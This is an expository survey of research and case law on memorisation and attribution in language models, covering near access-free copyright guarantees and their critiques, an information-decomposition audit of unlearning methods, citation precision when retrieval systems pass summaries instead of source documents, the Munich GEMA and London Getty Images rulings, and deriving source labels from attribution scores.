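Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a guarantee aimed at copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They compare a model p with a "safe" model that trained without access to a particular work C. The model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, prompt x and output y,

log₂ [p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)] ≤ k

The probability that p copies the work in response to a prompt is then at most 2ᵏ times the probability that the safe model does. If k is 10 and the safe model would produce a passage with probability 10⁻²⁰, p would produce it with probability at most about 10⁻¹⁷.

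*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users copy training text word for word. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so a user can recover a work a few bits at a time with a fixed series of prompts. In another construction, a prompt that contains only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect, makes the model reproduce the whole work. This can happen because the safe model's chance of copying need not be small when the prompt depends on the work. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

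Cohen also reviews earlier criticism. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi used an attack to make a supposedly protected model reproduce a chosen work, though their version of the protection differed from the original. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann raise the legal objection that copying a work from its owner is no more lawful if one would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Several critics doubt that developers could remove duplicates thoroughly enough for the guarantee to work, and Cohen agrees that this concern also applies to differential privacy.

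His own definition protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had been trained without that work and everything derived from it. He proves that differentially private training provides this protection when the dataset meets a strict rule against duplicates of copyrighted works. He also describes a proposal by Livni and co-authors for deciding when an algorithm has to credit its inputs. Under their definition, a differentially private algorithm never has to. Differential privacy keeps each document's effect small, so it makes sense not to credit any single document, but thousands of documents together can still determine an answer.

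### An audit of unlearning

A developer asked to delete someone's data may alter the trained model rather than retrain it, a practice called unlearning. The usual test, forget quality, measures how closely the altered model's outputs match those of a model trained without the data. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, January 2026) examines the model's internals instead.

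They use partial information decomposition with two sources: the model's internal states for a text before and after unlearning. The target is whether the text belonged to the deleted data. Information that only the earlier states provide counts as unlearned, and redundant information, which both provide, counts as residual knowledge. To estimate the redundant part, Goel and colleagues train a simple classifier on each model's states and force the two to make the same predictions. These are their results for a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, fine-tuned on profiles of invented authors:

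| Unlearning method | Forget quality (higher is better) | Residual knowledge in bits (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Gradient difference | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Retraining without the data | 1.00 | 0.003 |

NPO and SimNPO look equally good judged by their outputs, but NPO left nearly twice as much residual knowledge. RMU had a lower forget quality than either and left the least residual knowledge. On Llama, forget quality and residual knowledge ranked the methods in almost the same order, so outputs are not always misleading. The near-zero value for the retrained model is an important control, because a classifier that only recognised the topic of the deleted texts would have worked on that model too.

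Residual knowledge was also higher where attacks were better at reversing the unlearning, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a membership inference score.

The estimate is a lower bound, so an auditor can use a high value to reject a claim of deletion but cannot use a low one to certify it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no certified guarantee. Its result also depends on which of the competing definitions of redundancy the auditor adopts. The audit requires the model's internal states from before and after unlearning, so an outside auditor who receives only the final version cannot run it. The researchers compare this access to reading a program's source code, which reveals faults that testing from outside can miss.

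### When a summary replaces the source

To save computation, some retrieval systems give the model only summaries of the documents they find. A citation can then match the summary even though the original document doesn't support the statement. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody measured this in September 2026 on 944 factual questions. A citation counted as precise if a second language model judged that the cited text supported the statement.

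| What the answering model read | Precision against the text it read | Precision against the original documents |
|---|---|---|
| The full documents | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Sentences selected from them | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| A generated summary | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Summarising made the citations look much better when Mody checked them against the summaries. The 0.12 should be compared with the 0.51 for full documents, because many citations failed even without a summary.

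The summaries did not record their sources, so Mody had to search for them. For each summary, the software examined the ten most similar passages and kept any that supported the summary on their own. It found at least one for about 41 per cent of summaries, and when it found none, the citation scored zero, even though the support may have been spread over several passages. The low score against the sources therefore reflects both unsupported statements and failed searches. Nobody compared the automatic judgements with human ones, but another evaluation model gave a similar gap on 100 questions, with scores of 0.78 against the summaries and 0.13 against the sources.

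Mody measures support and does not test what caused the answers. Context-ablation scores also can't trace an answer through a summary to the original documents, because deleting the summary only shows how much the answer depends on the summary. To measure dependence on an original document, the experimenter has to delete the document, summarise the rest again and then ask the question. A profile should therefore state which text the model read and how each part of it was produced.

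### Memorised works in two courts

Two courts recently ruled on whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work. In Munich, the music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court held that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The legal exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself.

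The evidence came from a simple extraction test. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that asking ChatGPT for a song's lyrics or chorus was enough to obtain long, nearly identical passages. The court did not require GEMA to show where in the weights the text was. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out chance because the texts were long and complex. An experiment would use matched control passages to rule out chance. Both sides agreed that the training data had included the lyrics, which an outside auditor often cannot establish.

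Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was appealing. The company argues that its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that the Munich Regional Court also ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works imperfectly.

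A week before the OpenAI judgment, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith reached a different result in the High Court in London, in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. In the passage Wiggin (2025) quotes, she accepted that exposure to copyrighted works had altered the model's weights during training. But she found that the finished model did not store the works and was not an infringing copy.

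The judges had different arguments and evidence before them. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its rights. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not claim the model stored its pictures. Getty had also dropped its claims about training and the images that users generated. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* says the training claim failed because Getty lacked evidence that any training took place in the UK, a problem made worse by Stability's limited records. The London court therefore did not have to decide whether successful extraction would show that weights contain a copy. Its formal ruling, quoted in TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, concerns a model that does not "store or reproduce" any of the works, so a court could rule differently on a model that does reproduce them.

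The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. For now, a high influence score would be weak evidence of a copy under either judgment, because a work can change the weights without being recoverable from them. An extraction test comes closer to answering the question the Munich court asked. It does not identify which of many copies of a song the model learned from, but the court did not need to know that.

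### Deriving a label from the scores

The best argument for keeping source labels is that most people who ask for a source want to know what to do next, and they can't learn that from five numbers. A label also fits beside an answer on a screen, where few users would know how to interpret a whole-context score of 3.86.

A developer can keep this advantage by deriving the label from the scores. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer. The developer replaces the error on the retrieved page with the correct fact and asks again. If the wrong answer's probability falls below 0.05, the label is "correcting the page is enough". If it stays above 0.50, the label is "correcting the page is not enough", and anything in between is "undetermined". The actual cut-offs should depend on how serious each mistake would be.

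The developer can then test the rule on answers with errors planted in known places. If 12 of 200 labels are wrong, the error rate is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 10 per cent. A user sees one short label, and an auditor can also see the error rate and the scores behind the label. The label can also handle overlap, because it states whether correcting the page is enough without choosing between "retrieved" and "memorised".

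The stated error rate holds only for answers that resemble the test cases. Some labels are also much harder to test than others. An experimenter can plant an error in a context in seconds, but checking the label "learned from this document" requires training models with and without the document. An auditor who has only the finished model could use a weaker label, "the model can give this answer without the page", and check it with a closed-book test.
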